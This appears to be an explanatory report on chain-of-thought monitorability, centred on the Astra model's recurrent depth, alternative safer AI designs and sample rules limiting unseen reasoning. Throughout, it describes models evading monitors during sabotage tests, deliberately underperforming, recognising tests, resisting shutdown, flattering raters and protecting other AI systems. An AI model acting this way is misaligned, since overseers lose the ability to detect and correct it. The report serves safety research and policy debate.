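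Redwood Research found no open-source model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any secret model had more than twice that. The network that loops twice is therefore near the top of the existing range, while the one that never writes is about 5,000 times deeper than any of those open-source models. Looping does not always make a model unusually deep, since a 60-layer network that loops twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer one. The worry is that a developer can easily add more loops. Depth has barely grown in open-source models in recent years, so Redwood estimates that even doubling it would equal years of normal growth.

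The measure also helps classify less familiar designs. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, has a model feed its internal state back as in the last row of the table. Some newer models draft a whole passage and revise it over several rounds. If only text passes between rounds, the depth stays low. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes internal numbers between rounds, so its depth is high.

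Redwood acknowledges some bad results. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, scores high because of long sequences of very small calculations, which Redwood considers a flaw in the definition. Depth also counts only the steps available to a model, not how much the model achieves with them. Two networks with the same depth can differ greatly in what they can do without writing if one was trained better.

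### Why Astra's design caused alarm

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique improved the model's performance but made less of its thinking visible. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth.

Reusing a network's layers, or looping, is commercially attractive because it gets more steps of computation out of the same parameters. Hashim explains that a developer can therefore get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn notes that many businesses were complaining at the time about the cost of the most advanced models. According to Kahn, OpenAI used looping in only part of the network.

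Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If competitors copied the technique and each added more loops, models might eventually do all their reasoning where people couldn't read it.

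Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's flagship model from 2023. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised to share more about Astra's design later. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

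If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from being a model that can reason for thousands of steps without writing them down. In the table's terms, if GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra would have the equivalent of at most 200, so it would still need written reasoning for long problems. But outsiders cannot check the figure, because the depths of OpenAI's models are not public. The figure also doesn't measure how much more Astra can do in each pass than GPT-4 could.

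The dispute was awkward for OpenAI because Pachocki had signed the same warning as some of his critics. He and Greenblatt both co-wrote Korbak's paper. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper had asked developers to evaluate and report what is now in dispute.

### What tests of Astra found

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehavior from the model's reasoning, compared with earlier models. The results were worse than Pachocki's reply had suggested.

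The company ran the evaluations it had introduced in 2025 on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, but the main problem was that its reasoning was often short and sometimes absent. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length, though it remained in a few tests. Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's, but monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions still generally did worse with Astra.

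The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning. It estimated how long a problem could take a person before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score.

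Astra also had much more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary instructions while they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In the institute's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. A model that can follow harmless instructions like these in its reasoning may also be able to make that reasoning misleading. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

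In other tests, OpenAI told the models to do something forbidden and keep it secret. Astra went undetected more often than Sol when the monitor could read only the reasoning. Specialized monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly every attempt at sabotage, though Astra sometimes avoided setting off the most urgent alert in OpenAI's regular monitoring system. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly on a test.

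Reassuringly, when a secret task required long reasoning, Astra could not hide that reasoning in text about something else. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. But fewer problems are now hard enough to require this. Sol might have needed written reasoning to work out a plan that would take a person 20 minutes, while Astra might not.

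OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power.

Astra's good behavior in tests is weaker evidence than it appears, because its reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41% of samples at one of Astra's high settings for reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it had seen revealed little about how Astra would behave elsewhere. Apollo could measure these mentions only because Astra's reasoning was readable. A model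 with less readable reasoning might perform as well in the same tests without giving testers this reason to doubt the results.

The British institute also had trouble seeing Astra's reasoning. Outside users normally get a summary of a model's chain of thought, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. Where the institute could read the original text, it was usually understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases than before. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could get past a monitor.

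### Was the architecture to blame?

Recurrent depth may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It did not say the same about Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning, an ability that extra depth would be expected to improve. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant factor.

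OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that some architectural changes increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, as does any improvement in how well the model predicts text after its initial training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers called these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that models would become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent.

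draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, reached a similar view. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and developers constantly try to lower it. The post gathers evidence that whenever they succeed, models get better at working without written reasoning, and that architectural changes can add to the effect.

This partly supports Pachocki's prediction that monitoring would get harder anyway. A ban on recurrent depth would have removed one cause of the decline and left the others, including improvements in general ability, which every developer is working toward. A ban could still delay the decline, because a developer can add loops much faster than it can improve a model's general ability, and with enough loops a model would no longer need written reasoning even for hard problems.

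The trend extends beyond one company's design choices. On December 2, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

### What regulators did about Astra

No public evidence shows that a regulator influenced Astra's design, and officials had no rule on architecture to enforce. The British institute examined the model and OpenAI published its findings, but the institute is a research body and does not license AI systems.

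Constantin reports that under the European Union's code of practice, developers submit the kind of monitorability report that researchers had asked for in 2025 to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. These reports could help the office compare future models, but submitting one does not require a developer to change anything.

The public learned about Astra's architecture from an anonymous source, and Pachocki gave his figure for its depth after researchers objected. Three days after the release, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

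### Could people read the internal numbers instead?

Some researchers think that a model's written reasoning is too fragile a basis for safety policy. Developers adopted it because it made models better at hard problems, and its readability was a side effect. If models can do more and more without it, a policy that depends on it will become weaker. These researchers think people should instead learn to read the numbers inside the network, which exist whether or not the model writes anything. In every pass, even today's models do a lot of computation that never appears in the text.

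Korbak and colleagues also worry that firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its present form would prevent developers from training that reasoning directly. Such training might make a model much safer while making its written reasoning somewhat less trustworthy.

The simplest tools of this kind look for patterns in a network's internal numbers that tend to accompany misbehavior. OpenAI is investigating these tools and "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct, as alternatives to reading the chain of thought.

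In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described a more ambitious tool, the natural language autoencoder. It translates a model's internal numbers into ordinary text, then tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. Training improves the translation by making the reconstruction more accurate. In principle, a person could read the text to learn what a model was considering, even if the model had written nothing.

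Even if a model's internal state can be accurately reconstructed from the text, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. With enough training, the words could become an arbitrary code that stores the numbers well but misleads a human reader. Redwood Research therefore argues that a developer should not get credit for readable reasoning by translating a model's internal state into text this way.

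In June 2026, Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied DiffusionGemma, a model that does not reason only in text, and argued that they could often understand what its internal numbers represented. Redwood considers such work worthwhile, but doubts it can fully replace reading a model's written reasoning and expects it to become less effective as models grow. *Astra is hard to monitor* is more pessimistic. It argues that within a year developers will very likely no longer be able to rely on reading the chain of thought as they do now, and that there is no promising backup.

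Developers may also be able to make written reasoning more informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning reveals more about its eventual output. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts as a reward, so it avoids directly teaching the model to satisfy a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, each in a different way. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not degraded. But the three degraded models had been set up to demonstrate the problem, so it is too early to say whether the method would work on a model as capable as Astra.

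OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. It has not said what the limit is. Its researchers think written reasoning and tools for reading internal states can each catch things the other misses. Researchers can also use each to check the other. If a monitor flags a sentence in the reasoning as decisive, for example, they can look inside the network to see whether the model relied on it.

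## Are there AI designs that would be safer from the start?

Researchers have proposed AI designs meant to be safer, but none is as well tested as proof-of-stake was when Ethereum switched to it, after its developers had run it on a parallel network for 21 months. Most concern is about agents, AI systems that plan and act on their own to reach a goal. One proposed alternative is AI that predicts what will happen but has no goals, which is still mostly theoretical. Another is AI that acts only when a mathematical proof shows the action is safe. Proofs work for some software. A third is a set of separate tools that each do one kind of task. Such tools are already common but can't do everything agents do.

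### Why today's training may produce unwanted goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and 12 co-authors, proposed a system called Scientist AI that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio blames agents' misbehavior on how developers train them. Models first learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals such as staying alive. During reinforcement learning, they learn to flatter if human raters prefer flattery. And because a system can't finish a task after someone switches it off, training it to finish tasks may also teach it to resist shutdown.

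Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses, and predicts that misbehavior could get worse as models become more capable. Astra's good behavior in OpenAI's tests is only weak evidence against this prediction, because the model often recognized that it might be in a test.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI would learn from a rewritten version of its training data. If someone posts online that a drug cures migraines, an ordinary language model learns to write sentences like that. LawZero's software would instead record that a certain person made this claim on a certain date, which is true whether or not the drug works. It would record a claim as plain fact only if the claim came from a source such as a direct measurement, a completed calculation or a proof. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this step contextualization.

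The model would then look for explanations of the records. One is that the drug cures migraines, which the design requires the model to consider. Another is that the person sells the drug. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to favor true explanations because a single fact can explain many records, but they say this still needs testing.

The model's answer to any question would be a probability. Ideally, the model would calculate it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the drug has a 10% chance of working before anyone tests it, and a trial gives a result that would occur 80% of the time if the drug worked and 20% if it didn't. The chance that it works rises to (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. No computer could do this exactly for every statement about the world, so a neural network would approximate it. For hard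 questions, another component would propose intermediate steps in ordinary language, and the network would estimate the probability that each was true. People could read these steps, much as they now read a chain of thought.

Developers must also never reward the model for what its answers cause. Suppose a model predicts that a bank will fail, and the prediction makes customers panic and causes the failure. If developers rewarded the model for being right, it could learn to make predictions that come true because people act on them. LawZero's developers would therefore train each model on a fixed set of data and would not choose between versions based on what happened after release. They could add the bank's failure to the data for a later model, as another event to explain.

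### How it could check other agents

LawZero plans to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, such as Anthropic's Claude, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). If an agent proposed installing a software update, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the risk, and a separate program would decide whether to allow the update.

People would first have to describe a harm *H*, such as the loss of a hospital's patient records. Scientist AI would estimate the probability of *H* if the update went ahead and if it did not. In the formula that Bengio and colleagues propose, the program blocks the action if

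log-odds of *H* with the action − log-odds of *H* without it ≥ α

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and α is a threshold that people choose. If the update would raise the chance of losing the records from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, so a program with α set at 1 would block it. The rule assumes that doing nothing is safe. An AI that adjusts a patient's ventilator would need a different fallback, because doing nothing could harm the patient.

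Companies already use AI monitors, as OpenAI does with Astra, but those monitors are usually language models trained in much the same way as the agents they watch. *AI Safety* (2026) notes that some current models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. A monitor without goals would have no reason to do that. It could still make mistakes, so the paper recommends combining it with checks that don't depend on it.

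### Does the mathematics show that it would be safe?

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add more than an acceptable amount of risk even with the guardrail in place:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is defined for a huge, imaginary set of randomly generated predictors, grouped by accuracy. It is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

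The paper predicts that *R* will be tiny because a major harm would usually take many errors in the same direction. Its example is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 people, with 100 important moments in each person's conversations. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

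The paper presents this figure as illustrative, and its assumption that errors are independent is doubtful. A predictor that underestimated the danger of emotional dependence might make the same mistake with every user, so one flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. The theorem does not assume independence, but nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not confirm it. The proof is therefore most useful for identifying which assumptions need evidence.

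It also covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or a series of small risks that add up to a large one.

### Could someone turn the predictor into an agent?

A simple program could use Scientist AI to identify which of 1,000 possible actions would probably earn the most money, then carry out that action and repeat the process. The combined system would be an agent, even though Scientist AI itself had no goals.

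Bengio and colleagues accept this and plan to build such programs themselves for work that requires action. They reply that the goal would then be in code that people can inspect rather than somewhere inside a neural network, and that the guardrail would check each action. This is a good answer for a company that wants a safe agent, but it does not help if someone steals the model or downloads a public copy and removes the guardrail. A developer would therefore have to protect Scientist AI as carefully as any other powerful model.

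### How much of Scientist AI exists?

LawZero has published the theory but not a working system. The 2026 paper lists what the contextualization software must do but doesn't give a complete method for doing it. LawZero announced that Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 to help train and evaluate core components. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

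Nobody knows how capable Scientist AI would be. Its designers argue that the same training would make it both accurate and safe, but their case for its accuracy assumes ample data and computing power. The rule against rewarding consequences also means developers could not train it by letting it attempt tasks in the world and rewarding success, which is one of the main ways they now train agents. To work as a guardrail, Scientist AI would need to understand what an agent was doing, though it would not need to be as good at doing it. Each check would also take extra time and computing power.

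### Could developers prove that an AI's actions are safe?

Scientist AI would estimate the risk of an action. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Bengio, proposes asking for a proof that the risk is acceptable. The approach has three parts. For an AI that balances a national power grid, a world model describes mathematically how power stations, cables and demand affect one another. A safety specification defines what is acceptable, for example that the AI's decisions must not raise the chance of a blackout above a certain level. A verifier then checks a proof that, if the world model is correct, the AI's decisions meet the specification.

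The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this idea since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA first hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that required such proofs. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that by May 2026 ARIA considered timely international agreement on this less likely. She says the programme will focus on making society more resilient, for example by securing the software that runs infrastructure.

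ARIA had also planned to pay a team to develop AI specialized in writing proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he canceled the competition shortly before applications closed because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went toward tools for building mathematical models and checking proofs.

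### What AI can now prove about software

Proofs about software used to take so much work that few companies bothered. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026). seL4 has 9,300 lines of code, so they verified roughly one line per person per day.

AI has made formal software verification much cheaper. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude, because a small, well-tested program can check every step.

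Software is a good subject for proofs because its instructions determine what it does with any given input, as long as the hardware works as described. To break in by sending data over a network, an attacker has to find an input that makes the program misbehave. A proof that no such input exists rules out this kind of attack.

Even so, each proof covers only the properties someone chose to specify. One of Anthropic's results shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size. A proof about a program also doesn't stop an attacker from tricking an employee into revealing a password. ARIA estimates that attacks that rely purely on software flaws account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

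### Why the physical world is harder

The grid-balancing AI would need a proof about generators, weather and people, and nobody has a complete set of rules for how they behave. Engineers can still prove useful things about a simplified model. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy until it comes to rest at the bottom. If engineers can find a quantity that falls in the same way after any disturbance to the grid, they know the grid in their equations will settle. Such a quantity can be very hard to find but is much easier to check, so Ammann wants AI to search for it. The proof would not cover a storm that brings down a power line if the model left storms out.

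A specification can also leave out what people care about most. "Do not cause a blackout" is fairly easy to write in mathematics, but "do not harm anyone" is not. An AI could satisfy a rule against blackouts by cutting off a hospital's power whenever demand was high. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that the people who write it may overlook some kinds of attack. In its £20 million cybersecurity project, teams are meant to spend six weeks building and verifying a system, and independent attackers then spend a week trying to break it. The teams take another week to review the results and choose their next target.

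This is a reasonable answer for software, where a failed test does little damage and engineers can try again. It would be much less reassuring for an AI that designs new medicines, because some harms might take years to appear. Scientist AI has the same difficulty, since people have to define *H*. Bengio and colleagues reply that the definition can be imperfect, because training does not reward the model for avoiding *H* and so does not encourage it to exploit gaps in the wording.

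So proofs cannot yet replace the design of a general agent, but they can make the computers around it harder to break into. This would help even if nobody could read the agent's reasoning. The agent would lose little of its ability to do legitimate work, though developers would have to spend more on the surrounding software.

### Could many limited tools replace a general agent?

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone needs a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of AI systems that could together do any task people wanted. Each would do a limited job with limited time and resources. To build a bridge, for example, one system might propose designs, another might simulate them in high winds, and a third might estimate the cost. People would choose among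 the results. Drexler argued that even AI research could be automated like this, with some tools helping to build better ones.

Some narrow systems already work very well. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which biologists use widely, predicts the shapes of proteins. It can't send an email or look for security flaws, and it won't plan anything by itself. Someone who stole a copy could use it only to predict protein shapes, though they could still misuse it because some knowledge about proteins is dangerous.

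Most AI products aren't built the way Drexler described. Companies train one general model and adapt it to many jobs through instructions and permissions. Some coding products are closer to Drexler's idea because they divide work among several agents, each with its own task and a limited set of tools. But these agents are often copies of the same general model, so if one gets around its permissions, it can use everything the model learned in training.

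Users also have good reasons to want agents. A person who asks for a vacation would rather have it booked than get lists of flights and hotels. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would also become more capable than tools, because they can choose what to investigate and learn from the results. A company that offered only tools would then lose customers to one that offered agents.

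Drexler answered that a service can act for its user without broad or lasting goals. A travel service could have permission to spend $2,000 on one trip and stop once it had made the bookings. This works well for tasks with a clear end, but it is less convincing for running a business or a long research project, where much of an agent's value comes from dealing with problems nobody anticipated. The market has so far favored Branwen's view. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on general agents. Narrow tools can still suit a hospital or a power company with a well-defined task, but this trend suggests that developers will not limit themselves to tools without outside pressure. Some people want legal limits on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

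### How much money goes to these alternatives?

LawZero had raised more than US$35 million from donors by August 2025 (Hemmadi (2025), *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). According to LawZero, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to the organization in September 2026. The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026)). ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with a budget of £59 million.

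Large technology companies spend far more. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. At that rate, they match the whole Canadian and German commitment in about two and a half hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the companies' money pays for data centers that serve customers rather than for designing new models. But LawZero will have to spread its money over several years, and training a single leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

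The shortage of money matters more for some of these designs than for others. AI companies already pay to make their models better at writing proofs because customers want secure software. Many businesses will also pay for a good narrow tool. Scientist AI has less commercial support. A company might buy it as a guardrail, but someone first has to fund years of research to find out whether it works. So far, most of that funding has come from donors and governments.

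## Should a rule prescribe the design, test the result or reward the choice?

None of the designs meant to replace today's agents is ready for a government to require, so any rule lawmakers write now would have to suit language models much like the current ones. The rule could limit how much hidden reasoning a design allows, or it could allow any design as long as monitors still catch the model misbehaving. A government could also leave the choice to developers and make designs with readable reasoning more profitable.

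### A test of what a model can hide

In 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but posts his own opinions, started a debate on the forum LessWrong with *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*. Hubinger thinks the most important argument in the risk reports AI developers publish about their own models is that the models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. That argument depends on models having to write out their reasoning for such hard tasks and being bad at controlling what they write. He thinks latent reasoning, or neuralese, is dangerous almost entirely because it would make sabotage easier to hide.

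Some people expect researchers to learn to read a network's internal numbers well enough to make up for the lost text. Hubinger replies that if they are right, a test should confirm it. He proposes that developers use a model inside the company only if it can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could use any tools that the developer uses in practice to read internal numbers. Testers would get the model to try its hardest, because they want to know whether it could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to. Hubinger would start with a joint statement from the companies, possibly calling for legislation.

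A developer whose model failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to read. Unlike a ban on latent reasoning, the test would also cover a model that reasons in text but has learned to disguise its reasoning.

One of Hubinger's premises, that models have little control over their chains of thought, is weaker than it was in early 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this as a safety advantage. Astra, released six months later, had far more control than earlier models. Its greater control is a reason to run tests like Hubinger's and to doubt that every leading model would pass them.

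### The case for restricting the architecture

The main reply came from a participant who preferred Hubinger's test to no commitment but also wanted developers to promise not to train latent-reasoning models. By the time a company can test a finished model, many people have worked hard on it and want to release it. They would argue over whether the testers had pushed the model too hard, or whether a new monitoring tool was good enough, and the pressure would always favor using the model. Undoing a change of architecture means repeating a very expensive training run, so the participant expected companies to settle for a little extra training to "fix" the model instead.

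OpenAI released Astra even though its own tests had shown a decline in monitorability, which fits this prediction. But OpenAI had not promised to pass a test like Hubinger's, so the case doesn't prove that such a promise would fail.

A company might offer a repair like the extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar describe. Of the three degraded models it helped, one had learned to shorten its reasoning, another had learned to evade a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. None had lost monitorability because of its architecture, so there is no evidence yet that the method would work on a model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

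The reply also objected that tests cover only the misconduct testers already know to look for. Readable reasoning has revealed problems that nobody was testing for, such as faulty tests. A latent-reasoning model could pass every sabotage test and still make new problems harder for its developer to notice. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that a limit on architecture would be enough, because models with ordinary architectures also leave things out of their reasoning.

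Someone, apparently Hubinger, replied briefly that clear evidence of harm would make it easier for people inside a company to get latent reasoning removed from the next training run. The other participant agreed that evidence would help but feared it would come too late, because a new architecture might only make a model's ability to do unwritten reasoning grow faster from one generation to the next, rather than improve it suddenly.

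Suppose the longest problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning doubles in length with each generation under the old design, and grows by a factor of 2.5 under the new one. After one generation, the longest problem is 25% longer under the new design than under the old, a difference the company could easily attribute to better training data. After four generations, it is 2.4 times as long, but by then the company may have built its software and research around the new design.

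Developers could get some evidence earlier by training two small prototypes that differ only in architecture and comparing what each can do without writing out its reasoning. This might miss effects that appear only at full scale, so it reduces the worry about lock-in but doesn't remove it. Experience with other design rules is also a reason to act early. Tanker owners accepted double hulls partly because they could wait until their old ships wore out. A limit on latent reasoning would require the least rework if it came before developers rebuilt their models around it.

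Other participants disagreed about whether anyone could write such a limit. One thought "neuralese" was too vague a term for a rule that officials could enforce consistently, and preferred Hubinger's test. Another thought the vagueness applied mainly to written reasoning that drifts from ordinary language. This participant considered designs that allow unlimited unseen reasoning less likely, at about 25%, but more dangerous, and thought a rule could define them mathematically.

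### A sample limit on unseen reasoning

The best-developed definition uses opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation a model can do before something readable must appear. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out Redwood Research's version. They propose it for tracking and reporting, not as a legal limit. But officials could calculate it before training begins, which would avoid a fight over a finished model. A rule might read:

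> A developer may not train or use a general-purpose model with an opaque serial depth above 34,000, measured at the longest text the model can handle. The count includes memories and messages that models store or exchange in a form people cannot read. The regulator may grant an exception if the developer shows that monitors can detect misconduct in the model at least as well as in a similar model below the limit.

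The figure is twice the 17,000 that no open-source model reasoning in text exceeds, which leaves some room for secret models. For the earlier example of a 100-layer network with a depth of 8,600 per pass, the rule would work like this:

| What the developer does | Depth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the layers once per token | 8,600 | Allowed |
| Runs them three times per token | 25,800 | Allowed |
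| Runs them four times per token | 34,400 | Prohibited |
| Feeds the internal state back for 1,000 steps | 8,600,000 | Prohibited |
| Has the model reason for 1,000 steps in invented symbols | 8,600,000 | Prohibited |
| Lets ordinary training garble the written reasoning | 8,600 | Allowed |
| Rewards written reasoning that looks harmless | 8,600 | Allowed |

The limit would clearly separate ordinary models from those that can reason for hundreds of steps without writing anything down. It would also cover designs that a limit on the number of loops would miss. In one kind of looped network, the early layers can read results that later loops stored for previous tokens, so the unreadable chain grows with every token even if the network loops only twice.

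But the depth limit would miss some of the most likely ways for monitoring to get worse. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that exposed several Claude models' written reasoning to the signal that graded their behavior. Such errors can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, without changing the model's depth. Better initial training can also let a model do more in each pass at the same depth, and OpenAI found that this is one cause of stronger unwritten reasoning. A developer could also train a model within the limit on the outputs of a much deeper one. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the shallower model might pick up dangerous skills this way, such as hiding messages in its reasoning.

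The limit might not even have stopped Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI can be sure without knowing the model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models. If those had a depth of 10,000, Astra's would be 20,000 to 30,000, still within the limit. A limit low enough to rule out Astra for certain would leave ordinary models little room to grow.

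A stricter limit would also catch harmless designs. Repeated small calculations add more than 12,000 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth. They adjust 16 numbers at a time, use nothing the model has learned and could not hide a plan, but a limit of 12,000 would ban the model because of them. If an assistant built on the 100-layer network stored its memories of a customer as internal numbers, with each new memory building on the last, it would break even the sample limit by the fourth conversation. Sheffield and colleagues find such memories somewhat less worrying than rapid unseen reasoning, and suggest that a different definition could exempt links that form only once a day or once a week.

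The rule would also have to specify how to count depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated that the depth of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, was at most 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 for the same model, partly because they allowed several operations to count as one step. Finding the lowest possible figure is too hard in practice, so a developer near the limit could hire mathematicians to find a lower one. To prevent this, a regulator could set the limit at, say, 17 times the depth of Gemma 3 1B and require the same method for Gemma and the developer's model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released software that calculates upper bounds on depth automatically.

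Even a well-chosen number would become outdated. In open-source models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. If developers increase parameters with the square root of training computation, depth grows with the eighth root of computation. Training computation has been growing about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year. At that rate, the depth of ordinary models would rise from 17,000 to the limit in about three and a half years. By then, a model of any given depth could probably do more without writing. The limit could therefore be too strict for some harmless models and too loose for some dangerous ones.

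Regulators might do better to use the number to decide which developers must provide more evidence. They could require a developer planning a model deeper than 17,000 to test a prototype before the main training run. This resembles the combination of architecture and monitorability commitments that Hubinger's critic suggested. The exact figure would also matter less, because exceeding it would lead to a test rather than a ban.

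### A sample test of the result

Hubinger did not propose a passing score. With one added, a rule based on his idea might read:

> Before a developer uses a new general-purpose model for its own work, independent evaluators must get the model to attempt difficult sabotage tasks as well as it can. The developer may use the model only if no more than 1% of the attempts succeed unnoticed and its monitors wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest work.

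Evaluators would need many attempts. If a model failed all 300 independent attempts, they could be about 95% confident that its true success rate was below 1%. The tasks would also have to resemble real work, or the result would be a poor guide to the success rate in actual use. Without the limit on flagging honest work, a developer could pass by flagging everything. Even if only 1% of honest work were flagged, a company whose agents completed 100,000 tasks a day would have about 1,000 false alarms to check daily.

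A weak model could pass the test because it was bad at sabotage, but a strong one would need good monitors to pass. As Hubinger acknowledges, this makes the rule partly a capability cap, though a developer could lift the cap by improving its monitoring. One supporter in the thread liked this because ordinary progress also helps models reason without writing their steps down, and the rule would slow that progress until monitoring caught up.

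The hardest question is how much to train the model for the test. A model with too little training might fail because it wasn't trying, but almost any capable model might learn to beat a particular monitor with enough practice. Hubinger suggests evaluators should apply about as much pressure to evade monitors as the model faced in its actual training. This is sensible, but it assumes the developer knows how much pressure that was. According to Redwood Research, one of the errors that exposed models' reasoning at Anthropic went unnoticed for a long time.

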